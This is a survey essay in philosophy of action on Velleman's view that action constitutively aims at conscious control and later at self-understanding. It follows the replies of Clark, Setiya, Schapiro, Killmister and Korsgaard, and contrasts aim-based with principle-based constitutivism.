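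Velleman's explanation is that the reflexes, whatever they are directed *at*, "are not directed *by* you". On his view, you can leave details to your skill, such as how your fingers close on the glass, as long as you control whether you catch it.

Most people would agree that the reflex lacks something, but the cases don't establish Velleman's claim that it lacks a further *goal*. When the older child calls out, you also have time to think, you know what is coming and you could refuse. Someone who agreed with Hornsby might explain the difference without appealing to a further goal, by saying that only the second catch exercises your capacity to catch things at will.

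Velleman explains why the further goal can't be the good, as an old tradition has it. In its formal sense, "good" names no common goal. It does name one in a substantive sense, but if every action aimed at that, no one could deliberately do what she thought was bad, and Velleman thinks people can. In *Paradise Lost*, Satan resolves to make evil his good. Velleman takes this to mean only that Satan will count himself successful if he achieves evil, so Satan doesn't aim at the good in a substantive sense.

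Mele complained that Velleman paid too much attention to full-blooded action. Velleman replied that we apply the word "action" to whatever sufficiently resembles the clearest cases, and that how much resemblance is enough depends on the context, so it makes sense to begin with those cases. He admitted that he never got beyond them, but thought they raise much harder questions than our ability to chew gum does. Even if he is right, this focus limits his conclusion. If his argument works, conscious control is an aim of the clearest cases of action, but it remains open how much of it an ordinary absent-minded action must involve.

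### Control, and the aim of control

According to Velleman, when you catch the glass intentionally, you put out your hand to save it and also exercise control over doing so. If exercising control were itself a full-blooded action, you would have to control that too, and so on without end. Velleman avoids this regress by saying that exercising control is an activity but not an action. You do it only in the thin sense in which you also do a reflexive catch. He compares a full-blooded action to a company's business, which consists of people doing work and managers directing it. Likewise, neither your hand's movement nor your control of it is a full-blooded action by itself.

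The goal of this controlling activity has to be sub-agential, since only a being that is already an agent can have ordinary ends. A company can manage its work without aiming at maximum profit, so maximum profit is not part of what management is. He wants a goal that has to be present if anyone is to direct her behaviour consciously at all. His argument for what it is can be set out like this:

1. A full-blooded action consists of some behaviour together with the activity of consciously controlling it.
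2. Nobody can consciously control her behaviour without aiming to.
3. So in every full-blooded action the agent aims at conscious control of her behaviour.
4. Without that aim, the behaviour would be at best a well-coordinated reflex.
5. So conscious control is the constitutive aim of action.

Velleman calls this aim autonomy, and thanks Korsgaard in a footnote for publicly daring him to say so. The word suits his view that considerations are reasons because they bear on our autonomy rather than on our interests. He regards this view as Kantian in spirit, and adds that our interests may themselves bear on our autonomy.

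The argument depends mainly on premise 2, which Velleman introduces as a "hint" without arguing for it. The premise is somewhat plausible, because controlling seems like searching, which nobody can do without trying to find something. But a slow walker on a narrow path determines how fast the people behind him go, and he may know this without aiming at it. If we say that he affects their speed but doesn't control it, we are probably building the aim into the word "control". Premise 2 would then be true by definition, but the glass cases would not fully support premise 1.

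Williams attacks premise 2 directly with the case of someone who tries and fails to let her reflexes take over. She might be a pianist who wants her fingers to play by themselves but goes on directing every note. Velleman replies that her effort at control continues while she tries to relax it, and reminds Williams that the aim of control may be sub-agential, so the person need not be pursuing it as one of her own goals.

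The reply is coherent and describes the pianist's predicament rather well, but Velleman could use it against any counterexample. Whenever someone seems to have control without aiming at it, he can say that she is aiming at it on a lower level. He therefore needs an independent reason to think that the lower-level aim exists.

Velleman acknowledged in 2004 that assigning the aim to a sub-personal system causes another problem. A man whose nose swells up near a cat can watch it happen with detachment and some annoyance. If the aim of control belonged to a mechanism like the one behind the swelling, he could presumably be just as detached about it, and it would be unclear why he should regard it as a source of reasons. Such detachment would also conflict with Velleman's claim that nobody can stand apart from the motive behind her own reflection. Velleman now thought he had been "too hasty" in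 assigning the aim to a sub-personal system, and said that it belongs to the agent, though it is still not one of her ends. This revision brings the aim closer to being a desire that all agents share, but makes it harder to explain the pianist by saying that the aim isn't really hers.

### Knowledge that directs

Velleman suggests that in conscious control, being aware of what you are doing is *how* you control it. This makes your knowledge directive, unlike the receptive knowledge you get by looking. He considers two other ways the consciousness and the control might be related. They might be separate, so that you control your hand and also happen to know what it is doing, or controlling your hand might make you aware of doing so. In either case you would have to find out what you were doing by watching or by introspection, and Velleman agrees with Anscombe that agents normally know it without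 observation.

Velleman explains how knowledge could bring about what is known by distinguishing two ways of trying to accept what is true. You can accept something because it is true, as when you look into the kitchen and see that the light is on. Or you can accept something in a way that makes it true, as when you settle that you'll be in the pub at eight, and turn up as a result. In both cases you are trying to accept a truth, and if all goes well, you do. Velleman had already relied on the second way in *Practical Reflection*.

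Accepting that you'll be in the pub differs from merely wanting to be there, because you treat it as a fact about the evening rather than as something to bring about. It also differs from wishful thinking, as long as you're inclined to do what you accept you will do. So the method works only for your own behaviour, and you can't make it rain by accepting that it will. Velleman identifies intending something with accepting it in this directive way. He used to call intentions a kind of belief, but no longer minds whether we use that word.

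In both catches, your desire to save the glass causes your hand to move, and you are aware that it does. But in the reflexive catch, you first put out your hand, and that leads you to accept that you are doing so. In the intentional catch, your acceptance that you will put out your hand comes first and leads you to do it, so you act, as Velleman puts it, "after and because you know it".

### Holding back, then adding force

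Velleman explains why accepting that you will do something leads you to do it by supposing that you have an inclination to be in conscious control of your next move. Until you have accepted that you will do something, this inclination keeps you from doing it, because you would not be doing it knowingly. Once you have accepted that you will do it, the inclination adds to whatever other motives you have for doing it, because doing what you have accepted puts your awareness in control.

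Suppose, for illustration, that your motive to catch the glass has a strength of 5, your inclination towards control has a strength of 2, and your hand moves when the total is above 4. Before you accept that you'll make the catch, the inclination counts against moving, so the total is 5 − 2 = 3 and your hand stays still. After you accept it, the inclination counts in favour, so the total is 5 + 2 = 7 and your hand moves. In the reflexive case, the glass falls too quickly for the inclination to take effect, so the motive acts alone. Since 5 is above 4, your hand moves before you're aware of it.

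The outcome changes if the other motive is stronger or weaker:

| Strength of the other motive | Total before acceptance | Total after acceptance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 3 | You don't move, even if you accept that you will |
| 3 | 1 | 5 | You move only after accepting that you will |
| 5 | 3 | 7 | You move only after accepting that you will |
| 8 | 6 | 10 | You move without waiting to accept it |

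With these numbers, acceptance determines whether a person acts whenever the other motive is above 2 but no higher than 6. Above that range, the motive overpowers the inclination, as when someone blurts out an insult she was trying to hold back. Below it, a person can accept that she will do something and turn out to be wrong, like someone who goes to bed sure she'll get up at five to run. So anyone trying to accept the truth about her next move had better choose something she has enough other motive to do.

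The model also shows that the inclination towards control can't guide your choice between two equally strong desires. Suppose you want to catch the glass with a strength of 5, and also want, with a strength of 5, to let it smash and teach the child a lesson. You will do whichever you accept, and you will be in conscious control either way, so the inclination can support either choice.

The mechanism gives some independent support for premise 2, since your awareness would not direct anything without some inclination to do what you have accepted. But that inclination doesn't have to be towards control. A man who hated being mistaken could hold back until he had settled what he was going to do, and then do it so as not to have been wrong. His awareness would direct his behaviour just as Velleman describes, but he would be aiming at being right, with control as a by-product. Velleman's own 1989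 proposal was close to this, and he later moved back towards it when he made self-understanding the aim.

Velleman's account also has difficulty with accidents. Suppose Davidson's climber accepts that he is about to let go, and his horror at this loosens his fingers. He lets go because he has accepted that he will, but he isn't in control. Velleman can exclude this case by insisting that acceptance must work through the inclination and not through the climber's nerves. But the added motivation from the inclination might itself unnerve him. Velleman says that a full-blooded action is behaviour that "manifests" the inclination towards autonomy, and the climber's behaviour seems not to manifest it. To explain what manifesting is, however, Velleman would have to describe the right kind of causal route, which Davidson despaired of doing.

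### How recognising a desire becomes a reason

With this mechanism in place, Velleman goes back to reasons. You might think to yourself before catching the glass:

- I'd like to stop that glass from smashing.
- If I put out my hand, I can catch it.
- So I'll put out my hand.

This looks like a textbook internal reason. On the traditional view, the first line expresses your desire, the second expresses your belief, and these reasons influence you when the desire and belief move you to act. Velleman agrees that the desire and belief move you, but they also do so in the reflexive catch, when you haven't reasoned at all. He therefore denies that being moved by them is the same as being influenced by reasons.

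Velleman takes the first line to express your *recognition* that you want to save the glass. Together with the second line, it puts you in a position to think "I'm extending my hand in order to save the glass", which you can make true by accepting it. The desire and the recognition therefore make separate contributions. In the numerical illustration, the desire supplies the 5. Noticing the desire gives you a description of what you would be doing, so your inclination towards control stops holding you back and adds its 2, without making your desire to save the glass any stronger.

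Hussain (2004), in *The Guise of a Reason*, questions whether this captures what it is to see something as a reason. He grants that your awareness of wanting to save the glass helps explain your putting out your hand. But we can be aware that a fact would help explain an action without being aware that it justifies the action. A man may see that his spite would perfectly explain a cruel remark, which he could then make knowing full well what he was doing, and still doubt that his spite gives him any reason to make it. Hussain criticizes the version of the view on which the aim is self-knowledge, but the example is just as much of a problem for the version on which the aim is conscious control.

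If Velleman is right, reasons that mention desires do not get their influence from those desires. He suggests that considerations unrelated to a person's desires might then have the same kind of influence, provided that they too can give her directive knowledge. He doesn't return to Owen Wingrave, but the suggestion might apply to him. The thought "I am a Wingrave, and Wingraves become soldiers" offers Owen a description under which he would know what he was doing if he enlisted. It could therefore appeal to his inclination towards control even though he has no desire to be a soldier. But no other motive would support that inclination against everything he feels about the army, and in the illustration a strength of 2 is not enough to move anyone. Velleman might therefore agree with Owen's family that Owen has some reason to enlist, but it would be a weak one, and "I am Owen, and I hate all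 this" would describe his staying at home at least as well.

Velleman says repeatedly that he is only sketching this account and that it needs far more elaboration and defence than he can give it. In his 2004 replies, he points out that he had already disavowed the end of the essay as "tortured" and "unworkable" in his introduction to the book that reprinted it. He still defended the claim that action has a constitutive aim, but by then he had a different aim in mind.

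## 2000 to 2014: objections, and the change from control to self-understanding

Velleman's inclination towards control can support either of two equally strong desires, and it can also let the weaker of two desires prevail. Suppose that, as the glass falls, your desire to catch it has a strength of 5, and your desire to let it smash so that the child learns to be careful has a strength of 3. As before, your inclination towards control has a strength of 2, and a motive moves you when its total is above 4. If you accept that you will catch the glass, the total for catching it is 5 + 2 = 7, and you catch it. If you accept that you will let it fall, the total for letting it fall is 3 + 2 = 5. The inclination then counts against catching it, which reduces that total to 5 − 2 = 3, and you let it fall. You are in conscious control either way, so the aim of control doesn't favour catching the glass,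 even though you want that more.

The selection problem arises because Velleman wanted the aim of control to explain what reasons are, and reasons are supposed to favour some options over others. The aim rules out options that a person wouldn't carry out even if she settled on them, but it seems to give her no basis for choosing among those she would carry out.

### Clark's defence of the naive view

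Someone who thinks that people's reasons depend on what is good for them would not have this problem. If the glass smashes, you may cut your foot, and you will have to buy another. Clark (2001), in *Velleman's autonomism*, defends a view of this kind, which he calls naive. On this view, a person has a reason to do something because doing it is connected to her having a good life. Velleman had proposed to replace that connection with one between the action and her autonomy, by which he meant conscious control.

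Clark argues that autonomy cannot do this work, because Velleman also makes it a condition of acting at all. Lindeman (2017), in *Constitutivism without Normative Thresholds*, reports the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Every action aims at autonomy.
2. Behaviour is not an action unless the agent has autonomy.
3. So every action achieves its aim.
4. If that aim is the only source of reasons for and against actions, there is no reason against an action that achieves it.
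5. So nobody could rationally criticise any action.

The conclusion is absurd, because a man who knowingly spends the rent on lottery tickets is in conscious control, and there is plenty to criticise in what he does. The selection problem was that you couldn't use the aim to choose between catching the glass and letting it fall. In this argument the same fault appears after the choice, because nobody could use the aim to say that you chose badly.

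Velleman could reply that control comes in degrees and that acting requires only some of it. Clark doubts that this helps, because every action has already achieved the aim of having *enough* control to act, so that aim can't rank one option above another. An aim of having as much control as possible would rank options, but strangely. You have more control over crooking your finger than over a game of tennis in a high wind, but that is no reason to crook your finger instead of playing tennis.

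Lindeman sees another problem with theories that require a thing to achieve some minimum of success to count as a member of its kind. Very bad coffee is still coffee, and people who say "This is so bad, it's not even coffee" are exaggerating. Likewise, someone who acts extremely badly still acts.

Velleman accepted the main point. In the introduction to his 2000 collected papers, he wrote that if autonomy were the constitutive aim of action, every action "would turn out to be a success".

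It doesn't follow that the naive view is right. Velleman had turned to autonomy because he thought that anyone who names a particular thing as the source of reasons must show that everybody ought to care about it. Clark also replies to this objection, but the naive view still seems vulnerable to it. A woman might ruin her health nursing an ungrateful brother and regret nothing. Clark could say that devotion to others is part of her good life. But if whatever she does wholeheartedly is part of her good life, "good" is again a merely formal word.

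People who deliberately do what is bad for them are less of a problem for Clark than they may seem. Kirwin (2023), in *The Guise of the Good and the Agential Perspective on Action*, lists Velleman and Setiya among the critics of the old doctrine that agents always see some good in what they do. That doctrine is about what agents pursue, whereas Clark's naive view is about what gives them reasons. Someone who deliberately does what is bad for her could be acting against her reasons.

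### Doing what makes sense

Velleman instead adopted the aim of doing what one can make sense of (the intelligibility aim). It resembles the desire for self-understanding in his 1989 book, and he developed it in the 2000 introduction and in *How We Get Along* (2009).

For Velleman, "it makes sense to leave now" means that one could explain leaving by one's motives, habits, character and circumstances. The phrase usually means that there is good reason to leave, but he can't use it that way, because he would then be explaining reasons in terms of reasons.

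On Velleman's view, an agent wants to be able to describe what she is doing in a way that helps to explain it. Jonathan Dancy asked how there could then be reasons *against* doing something. Velleman answers that some true descriptions make an action harder to understand. If Dancy finds himself at the till and wonders what he is doing, the description "buying shoes I don't need" will only puzzle him more, so it is a reason not to buy them.

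*How We Get Along* begins with a fit of crying. At first you are just sobbing. If you couldn't think what you were crying about, you would wonder why you were crying, and the tears would taper off. If you do know, you may go on to have a good cry, and understanding why you are crying helps to keep you going. Velleman thinks the good cry is an action and the initial sobbing is not. Grief is the main motive in both. The drive to understand yourself can only strengthen or weaken the effect of other motives, much as the inclination towards control did in his 1996 account.

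The new aim does rank options. You are in conscious control whether you catch the glass or let it fall, but one will usually be easier to explain. If you hate waste and the child is only three, it would be odd to let the glass smash. If you had always believed that children should learn from their own accidents, letting it fall might make more sense. On this view, what a person has most reason to do depends on what she is like.

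A person can also fall short of the new aim. The man who bought the lottery tickets may have understood his action well enough to perform it, even though paying the rent might have made much more sense. Flummer argues that Clark's 2001 objection still succeeds, since Velleman now seems to hold that an action is correct if and only if the agent knows what she is doing. If she must also know this in order to act, every action is correct again. This is a good objection if the aim is all-or-nothing, but it has less force if agents aim at doing whatever makes *most* sense, since something can then count as an action and still be the wrong choice.

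Velleman supports the new aim by observing that people justify what they do in ways that have little to do with achieving goals. Someone whistles because he is happy. A guest who hears "Here already?" replies "I'm punctual". Velleman thinks that forcing these answers into the form "I wanted X, and this was a way to get X" distorts them, and that what they share is that they make the behaviour intelligible. They do make it intelligible, but it is less clear that they justify it. A guest who arrives an hour late and says "I'm always late" has explained himself just as well, but his host probably won't think he has given a good reason.

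An obvious objection is that a woman who puts on her glasses does so to read the small print, not to understand herself. Velleman agrees, and compares self-understanding with efficiency. A courier can't pursue efficiency by itself. He has to be trying to do something, such as deliver parcels, before he can try to do it efficiently, and he doesn't deliver the parcels *for the sake of* efficiency. Likewise, the woman's aim is to read, and she also wants to do it in a way that makes sense.

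The comparison answers the objection, but it doesn't support all of Velleman's claims about the aim. A courier can use efficiency to choose a route, but not to decide whether to deliver parcels or go fishing, whereas Velleman needs the aim of intelligibility to help people choose between goals. And a courier who doesn't care about efficiency is still a courier, so the comparison is no evidence that agents must care about making sense.

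Clark, Schapiro and colleagues (2014) raised objections to the book in a symposium in the journal *Abstracta* (*Special Issue VII*), and Velleman replied. Tamar Schapiro questioned the analogy that runs through the book, in which an agent is like an actor improvising the part of himself, who wants to act in character so that he, as his own audience, can follow the performance. She pointed out that an audience usually understands what is going on when the acting is bad, but is bored because they wanted to lose themselves in the story. Velleman granted that audiences have interests that agents lack, but thought they could lose themselves in a story only if they found the characters believable, which requires behaviour that makes sense. That seems right about the theatre, but it means an audience needs intelligibility for the sake of other things, whereas Velleman thinks agents want to understand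 themselves whether or not it helps them get anything else.

### Whether this is still a desire for control

Velleman still thinks that agents control what they do. In the 2014 symposium, he describes the change from sobbing to having a good cry as a change from behaviour outside your control to behaviour within it. But he now thinks you aim to understand what you are doing, not to control it. You end up in control because you hold back from what you can't understand and go ahead with what you can. Similarly, a man who checks the oven twice because he hates burnt food ends up with a safer kitchen, whether or not he cares about safety.

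The desire to understand oneself is also distinct from the desire to control one's own conduct. Years after leaving a job, a woman may reread her old diaries and finally see why she left. This satisfies her wish to understand herself but gives her no control, since she has already left. And someone might want to stay in command of herself without any curiosity about why she does what she does. Velleman thinks the wish for self-understanding comes from a general desire to understand things, which people apply to themselves because they are among the things they encounter.

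So by 2000 the most prominent defender of the view that every agent wants conscious control no longer held it. He kept a version of the first step of the four-step argument, that acting involves conscious control, but gave up the second, that a being can have such control only by aiming at it. His remarks on the third step, that all agents share a desire, now concern a different desire.

### Setiya: knowledge without a desire for it

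Kieran Setiya agrees with Velleman that desires and beliefs alone don't explain why people who act for reasons normally know what they are doing. Velleman thinks that agents want this knowledge and hold back from acting until they have it. Setiya thinks that an intention is both a belief about what one is doing and a motive for doing it. If so, anyone who acts intentionally has some knowledge of her action from the start, and we don't need to suppose that she wanted it. Similarly, someone who glances at a sign in her own language understands it whether or not she cares what it says.

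If Setiya is right, Velleman has treated something that agents have as something they seek. Setiya's objection is part of a wider attack on what he calls ethical rationalism. Silverstein (2010), in *The Standards of Practical Reasoning*, describes this as the view that one can understand what it is to reason well about what to do without relying on any idea of good character. A rationalist might hope to derive the standards of such reasoning from the nature of agency, and the aim Velleman attributes to agents would be one way to do that. Setiya thinks the nature of agency includes too little to supply them.

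Lindeman attributes a dilemma to both Setiya and David Enoch, who is better known for objecting that a being without the aim might have no reason to regret lacking it. If philosophers assume very little about what all agents are like, they can't derive many norms from it, and if they assume a lot, their assumptions will be as controversial as the norms. Velleman's change of aim illustrates the dilemma. It is fairly plausible that everyone who acts is in some sort of conscious control, but this doesn't rank their options. An aim of doing what makes most sense would rank them, but it is much harder to believe that every agent has that aim.

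In the symposium, Velleman defends the aim by arguing that it explains three features of action besides self-knowledge: we choose between alternatives, we can commit ourselves in advance, and reasons guide us. Setiya's account of intention explains more simply how we know what we are doing, so the case for a desire rests mainly on these other features. The most important is choosing between alternatives, which was central to Velleman's next exchange with Clark.

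### Clark's searchers

Setiya denies that actions aim at making sense. In *Inescapability and the Analysis of Agency*, Clark (2014) grants for the sake of argument both that they do and that Velleman's whole theory of reasons is right, but argues that it doesn't follow that all agents share a motive.

Velleman's "Kantian strategy" is to show that some reasons could apply to every agent even though, as Williams thought, reasons depend on motives. For this he needs a motive that all agents share. Clark notes that such a motive would allow for universal reasons but not guarantee any, because what makes sense for each person might always depend on her other desires as well.

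Clark asks us to call anyone who ever looks for anything a searcher, and to compare two claims:

- *Local*: for any object, whoever searches for that object must have the motive of finding it.
- *Global*: there is some motive that anyone who searches for anything must have.

The local claim is nearly trivial, because searching for your keys just is trying to find them. The global claim doesn't follow, because one person may be looking for her keys and another for his dog, and there may be nothing that every searcher has to look for.

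Clark argues that searchers need not all share a motive of "finding things". Clark can make clear sense of that motive only as a wish to find something or other. People sometimes have this wish, and it might lead someone to join an egg hunt, or to pick a target such as the world's largest frying pan and look for it. But most people start searching because they need a particular thing, and there could surely be someone who never searched for any other reason.

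He then makes the same distinction for action. He imagines that he is cooking shrimp Alfredo and also sighing, without being aware of the sighs. On Velleman's theory, the cooking is an action because he is trying to do it in a way that makes sense, and the sighing is not. He isn't cooking in order to sigh more intelligibly, so the aim that makes his cooking an action must concern his cooking. That gives another pair of claims:

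- *Local*: anyone whose doing φ is an action must have the motive of making sense of what she does as regards φ.
- *Global*: there is some motive that anyone who performs any action must have.

Someone who has never heard of shrimp Alfredo does not aim to make sense of cooking it, but she is still an agent. The same goes for anything else a person might do. As long as there is nothing that every agent has to do, the local claim can be true while the global claim is false. Clark finds support in Velleman's own remark that a believer aims to get a particular proposition right, "not necessarily with any designs on truths in general".

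Clark offers two guesses about why the inference is tempting. The first is that all searchers may share a hope, since people who expect to search for things will hope not to fail. But they have this hope because they expect to search, and it doesn't lead them to look for anything, whereas Velleman needs a motive that leads people to act. The second guess is that we mistake a shared property for a shared motive. Every searcher has the property of wanting to find something, even if no two want to find the same thing.

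Clark claims to have shown only that Velleman can't derive a shared motive from his analysis of action, not that no such motive exists. He suggests that Velleman could instead rely on a claim about human beings. Velleman already distinguishes two ways in which the aim is inescapable. He thinks that no agent could lack it, and also that people by nature can't help trying to understand themselves, except temporarily, as when they are asleep or daydreaming. The second claim could be true even if the first were false, but it is about human nature and wouldn't show that agents of other kinds have the aim.

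### Velleman's reply to Clark

In the symposium, Velleman objects that Clark has added the words "as regards φ" to his analysis. Velleman holds that to act is to do something in an attempt to behave in a way that makes sense. Once Clark has decided on shrimp Alfredo, this becomes an attempt to cook shrimp Alfredo in a way that makes sense. But before that, Clark may have been wondering whether to cook it, heat up some soup or go out. An aim that concerned only shrimp Alfredo could not have helped him choose among these, so he must have had the aim of doing whichever made the most sense.

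Velleman also thinks that searching is a misleading comparison. One can see why by looking at where the word "if" comes in:

- *Searching*: for any x, if you are searching for x, you aim to find x.
- *Acting*: you aim at this: for any x, to do x only if doing x makes sense.

A woman wondering whether to phone her former husband at midnight already aims to do so only if it makes sense, whereas a woman who is only wondering whether to look for an old photograph does not yet aim to find it. The first woman can achieve her aim by not phoning. The aim doesn't require her to do as many intelligible things as she can, just as believers don't have to collect truths. She must also have some other motive for what she does.

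The point about choice is a good one, but Clark could accept it and still deny that all choices share a single motive. He could say that each choice has its own aim. Tonight a person aims to do whichever makes the most sense out of shrimp, soup and a restaurant, and tomorrow she will aim to do whichever makes more sense out of the bus and the bicycle. But these aims differ only in their options, so it seems artificial to call them different motives. Hungry people each want food for themselves, and we still say they share a motive. Clark's argument is strongest when the aim concerns shrimp Alfredo and less convincing when it concerns "whatever I do next", since every agent making a choice has a next thing to do.

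Velleman adds that a general aim has an explanation that a series of separate aims would lack, because we should expect it if people apply their general wish to understand the world to themselves. This is a good reason to think that human beings have the general aim, but it gives us no reason to think that an agent with no interest in understanding the world would have a standing wish to understand itself.

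### Saboteurs, idlers and people who act on a whim

Self-destructive people look like possible exceptions to the claim that every agent aims to make sense to herself. Killmister's *The Woody Allen Puzzle* describes people who knowingly wreck their careers or relationships and consider their urge to do so unreasonable. Some even cite the urge as their reason. For example, one of them might miss a job interview on purpose and say she did it because ruining things is what she does.

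She understands herself very well and acts completely in character, so she is not a counterexample. But Velleman's view seems to give her a *reason* to miss the interview, just as it would give a lazy man a reason to stay on the sofa, because that is what one would expect of him. Velleman can reply that people with conflicting motives are hard to understand, and that they would make more sense to themselves if they reformed. But the effort of reforming may itself be out of character, and he allows that someone can be stuck in this way. The objection casts doubt on his theory of reasons but leaves open whether all agents have the aim.

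Killmister instead thinks that theories like Velleman's have to call the saboteur fully autonomous, because she acts on what she takes to be a reason, and that this leaves out her ambivalence. In Killmister's view, autonomy has separate dimensions, including whether a person thinks her motives reasonable, where the saboteur does badly, and whether her intentions match what she thinks she has reason to do, where she does well. The saboteur consciously controls what she is doing, but it is doubtful whether she governs herself by values she accepts as her own.

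Weakness of will is harder for Velleman to explain. Schapiro imagines sitting down to mark papers and finding, an hour later, that she has been shopping online instead. She might exclaim, "I don't know what I've been doing!" Schapiro doubted that Velleman had this kind of failure in mind when he wrote about intelligibility, but he replied that it was precisely what he meant. In 2004, however, he had explained weakness of will in almost the opposite way. A person can respond to what makes an action intelligible while mistakenly believing that other considerations are guiding her, and so fail to do what she thinks she has most reason to do. On that account, an hour of shopping might have made sense to a bored woman who thought she ought to be marking. Velleman could say that there are two kinds of weakness, but he would then have to accept that some weak-willed people can make sense of what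 they do.

Whims cause a different problem. Anscombe discussed someone who wants a saucer of mud for no particular reason, and Warren Quinn a man who turns on every radio he sees, though he doesn't want to hear anything. Velleman could say that "I just felt like it" is enough of an explanation. But if a bare urge always makes an action intelligible, the aim excludes hardly anything, and if it doesn't, some people could act on urges they don't understand. If Quinn's man hesitated when he noticed how odd his behaviour was, Velleman would have some evidence that even this man has the aim.

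Some people say they don't care whether they make sense. To tell whether they lack the aim of making sense to themselves, we have to look at what they do as well as what they value. Suppose Ada and Ben have each forgotten why they are walking up Fifth Avenue. Ada stops and tries to remember, although she finds self-understanding tedious and would happily be rid of her need for it. She has the aim but is indifferent to it, like the mother who would rather not know the truth about her son but can't help responding to evidence. Ben keeps walking, choosing his turnings and waiting at the lights, with no inclination to work out what he is doing. If he is always like this, he lacks the aim.

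Only Ben would be a counterexample, and Velleman would probably reply that Ben's walking is not full-blooded action. That reply is too easy unless there is a way to tell whether an action is full-blooded without first asking whether the aim is present. Velleman's own list of what the aim explains suggests one. If Ben could weigh alternatives, make and keep promises, and act on good reasons, all without any wish to understand himself, then the aim would not be what explains these abilities. If he could not do these things, Velleman's reply would be much stronger.

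Velleman cites experiments in social psychology as evidence that people do aim to understand themselves. People tend to come to believe what experimenters get them to assert, and to act in line with emotions that experimenters have led them to think they feel. He concludes that people have a strong and largely unconscious drive to make their behaviour fit their ideas about themselves. The experiments do suggest such a drive, but its goal could be something other than understanding. Someone who has said a thing in public may come to believe it because she doesn't want to think of herself as a liar. And since the subjects were all human, the results can't show that other kinds of agents would have the drive too.

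### Agents who find the aim arbitrary

In 2004 Velleman conceded to Setiya and Hussain that having a drive doesn't settle whether one approves of it as a guide to what one should do. Borrowing an idea from Nishiten Shah, he suggested that people *adopt* the norm of doing what makes sense. They are already inclined to follow this norm, and adopting it makes them more consistent and so easier to understand. The aim of making sense would therefore lead people to endorse it.

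An objection published in 2016 is that Velleman's standard, on which actions are justified by making sense of the agent, would lead some people to reject it. Take a committed utilitarian, who believes that only happiness matters. Velleman himself wrote in 1989 that people who think of themselves as consequentialists will think it makes no sense for them to consider other kinds of reason. Whether an action would make her intelligible is a different question from whether it would make anyone happier. So given her character, the attitude that makes most sense for her is that being intelligible is no justification at all. She has then deliberated correctly by Velleman's own standard and concluded that the standard is arbitrary.

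The utilitarian in this objection has the aim and is guided by it even as she rejects it, whereas Enoch's objection requires us to imagine a being that lacks it. She might then wonder whether to trust any of her practical conclusions, including her utilitarianism, since the aim she rejects helped to produce them all. On Velleman's theory, there is no general answer, because what she should conclude depends on what it would make sense for someone like her to conclude.

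Her case is especially awkward for Velleman because he wanted to keep what was attractive in Williams's view of reasons. Many philosophers who think that reasons depend on a person's motives make an exception for motives that she disowns. They would say that an addict's craving gives him no reason to take the drug if he wishes he were rid of it. If the utilitarian disowns her wish to make sense of herself, they should say that it gives her no reasons either. Velleman can insist that she is still an agent and still has the aim, but then the reasons that were supposed to apply to every agent would not apply to her.

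## 1999 to 2018: rival accounts of what every agent must have

Korsgaard and Velleman are both constitutivists, meaning they trace at least some reasons to what it is to be an agent. Velleman thought every agent must have a certain motive, whereas Korsgaard thinks certain principles bind every agent. If she is right, all agents could be autonomous without all wanting the same thing.

Katsafanas divides constitutivist theories along these lines. Aim-based theorists, whom he also calls Humean, argue that all actions share an aim. They then add a principle that he calls Success:

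- If X aims at G, then G is a standard of success for X, and it generates reasons for action.

Principle-based theorists, whom he calls Kantian, don't rely on Success. They argue that nobody can act without committing herself to certain principles, and they derive an agent's reasons from that commitment. They distrust aims because aims come with motives, which they regard as external to the will. On their view, someone who merely follows a motive isn't governing herself, even if every agent must have that motive.

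### Winning a fight and running a country

In Velleman's 1992 account, the woman who is tempted to stay in bed gets up because her desire to act in accordance with reasons adds its strength to her desire to catch the train. Korsgaard's *Self-Constitution in the Ethics of Plato and Kant* (2008, first published in 1999) describes a similar "Combat Model", in which reason and passion are separate sources of motivation that struggle for control. Korsgaard prefers the "Constitutional Model" she finds in Plato and Kant. In this model, reason and passion have different jobs, and a movement is a person's action if it comes from her constitution, and so from her as a whole.

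Garnett (2011), in *Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency*, explains Korsgaard's model with a political example. If a Canadian pundit demands that Iran stop developing nuclear technology, he speaks only for himself. If the foreign minister makes the same demand, Canada makes it, because the country's constitution gives the minister that role. It doesn't matter which of them is more forceful. Korsgaard thinks a person's reason has a similar role, which is to approve or reject what their desires propose. If reason were only one more force that happened to win, the person would be a "mere passive spectator" of the fight.

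Velleman can answer that there is no spectator, since on his view the desire that tips the balance is playing the woman's own part.

In *Self-Constitution* (2009), Korsgaard defines acting as making yourself the cause of some end, and she derives two requirements from this definition. To be the *cause* of the end, you must take means that would bring it about, which she calls efficacy. For *you* to be the cause, the movement must come from you and not from a force at work in you, which she calls autonomy. She identifies efficacy with Kant's hypothetical imperative, which tells us to take the means to our ends, and autonomy with his categorical imperative, which tells us to act only on maxims that we can will as universal laws. A maxim is a plan to do a certain thing for a certain end, such as going for a walk to clear one's head.

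It isn't obvious why a movement should come from you only if you can will your maxim as a universal law. Korsgaard's argument for this runs roughly as follows:

1. A giraffe with an impulse to run simply runs, but people are aware of their impulses and have to decide which to act on.
2. To decide, a person needs a principle of choice, such as "do the honourable thing" or "do whatever I most feel like doing".
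3. A principle covers all relevantly similar cases, so anyone who chooses on principle wills her maxim as a universal law.
4. Suppose someone willed each thing for one occasion only, with no implications for any other. She would have no principle of choice, and nothing in her would be distinct from her impulses. She would be "a mere heap" of them.
5. A heap of impulses doesn't act.
6. So anyone who acts wills her maxims as universal laws.

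The conclusion is less demanding than it sounds, because even "do whatever I most feel like doing" is a universal principle. It also doesn't commit agents to morality, since two people who want the same object might each accept that both have reason to shoot the other for it. Korsgaard therefore gives further arguments to show that agents must act on reasons that others can share.

Garnett objects to step 4 with a case from Frankfurt. A mother has concluded that she has better reason to give her child up for adoption, but she can't sign the papers when the time comes. She sides with her desire to keep the child. She wants this desire to move her now, and has no view about what other mothers should do, or about what she should do with another child. She seems to will something for this occasion only, and it would be strange to deny that she acts.

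In a footnote, Korsgaard argues that such a person could pick out the desire she identifies with only as "the one I am acting on now", so her thought would be the empty one that she is acting on whatever she is acting on. Garnett replies that the mother can think of her desire as one of a certain type while wanting only this instance of it to move her. Similarly, her child knows that his blanket is a blanket, but wants no other, even one exactly like it. This seems right, and it means that Korsgaard hasn't ruled out Frankfurt's view that a desire about one's own desires could play the role she gives to a principle.

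### How a principle differs from a desire

Korsgaard compares the principles of action to those of logic. If a man believes that the library is closed on Mondays and that today is Monday, logic commits him to concluding that it is closed today, whether or not he wants to be logical. If he doesn't care about logic and sets off for the library, he has made a mistake. But Nora does nothing wrong if she stops wanting tea and doesn't make any.

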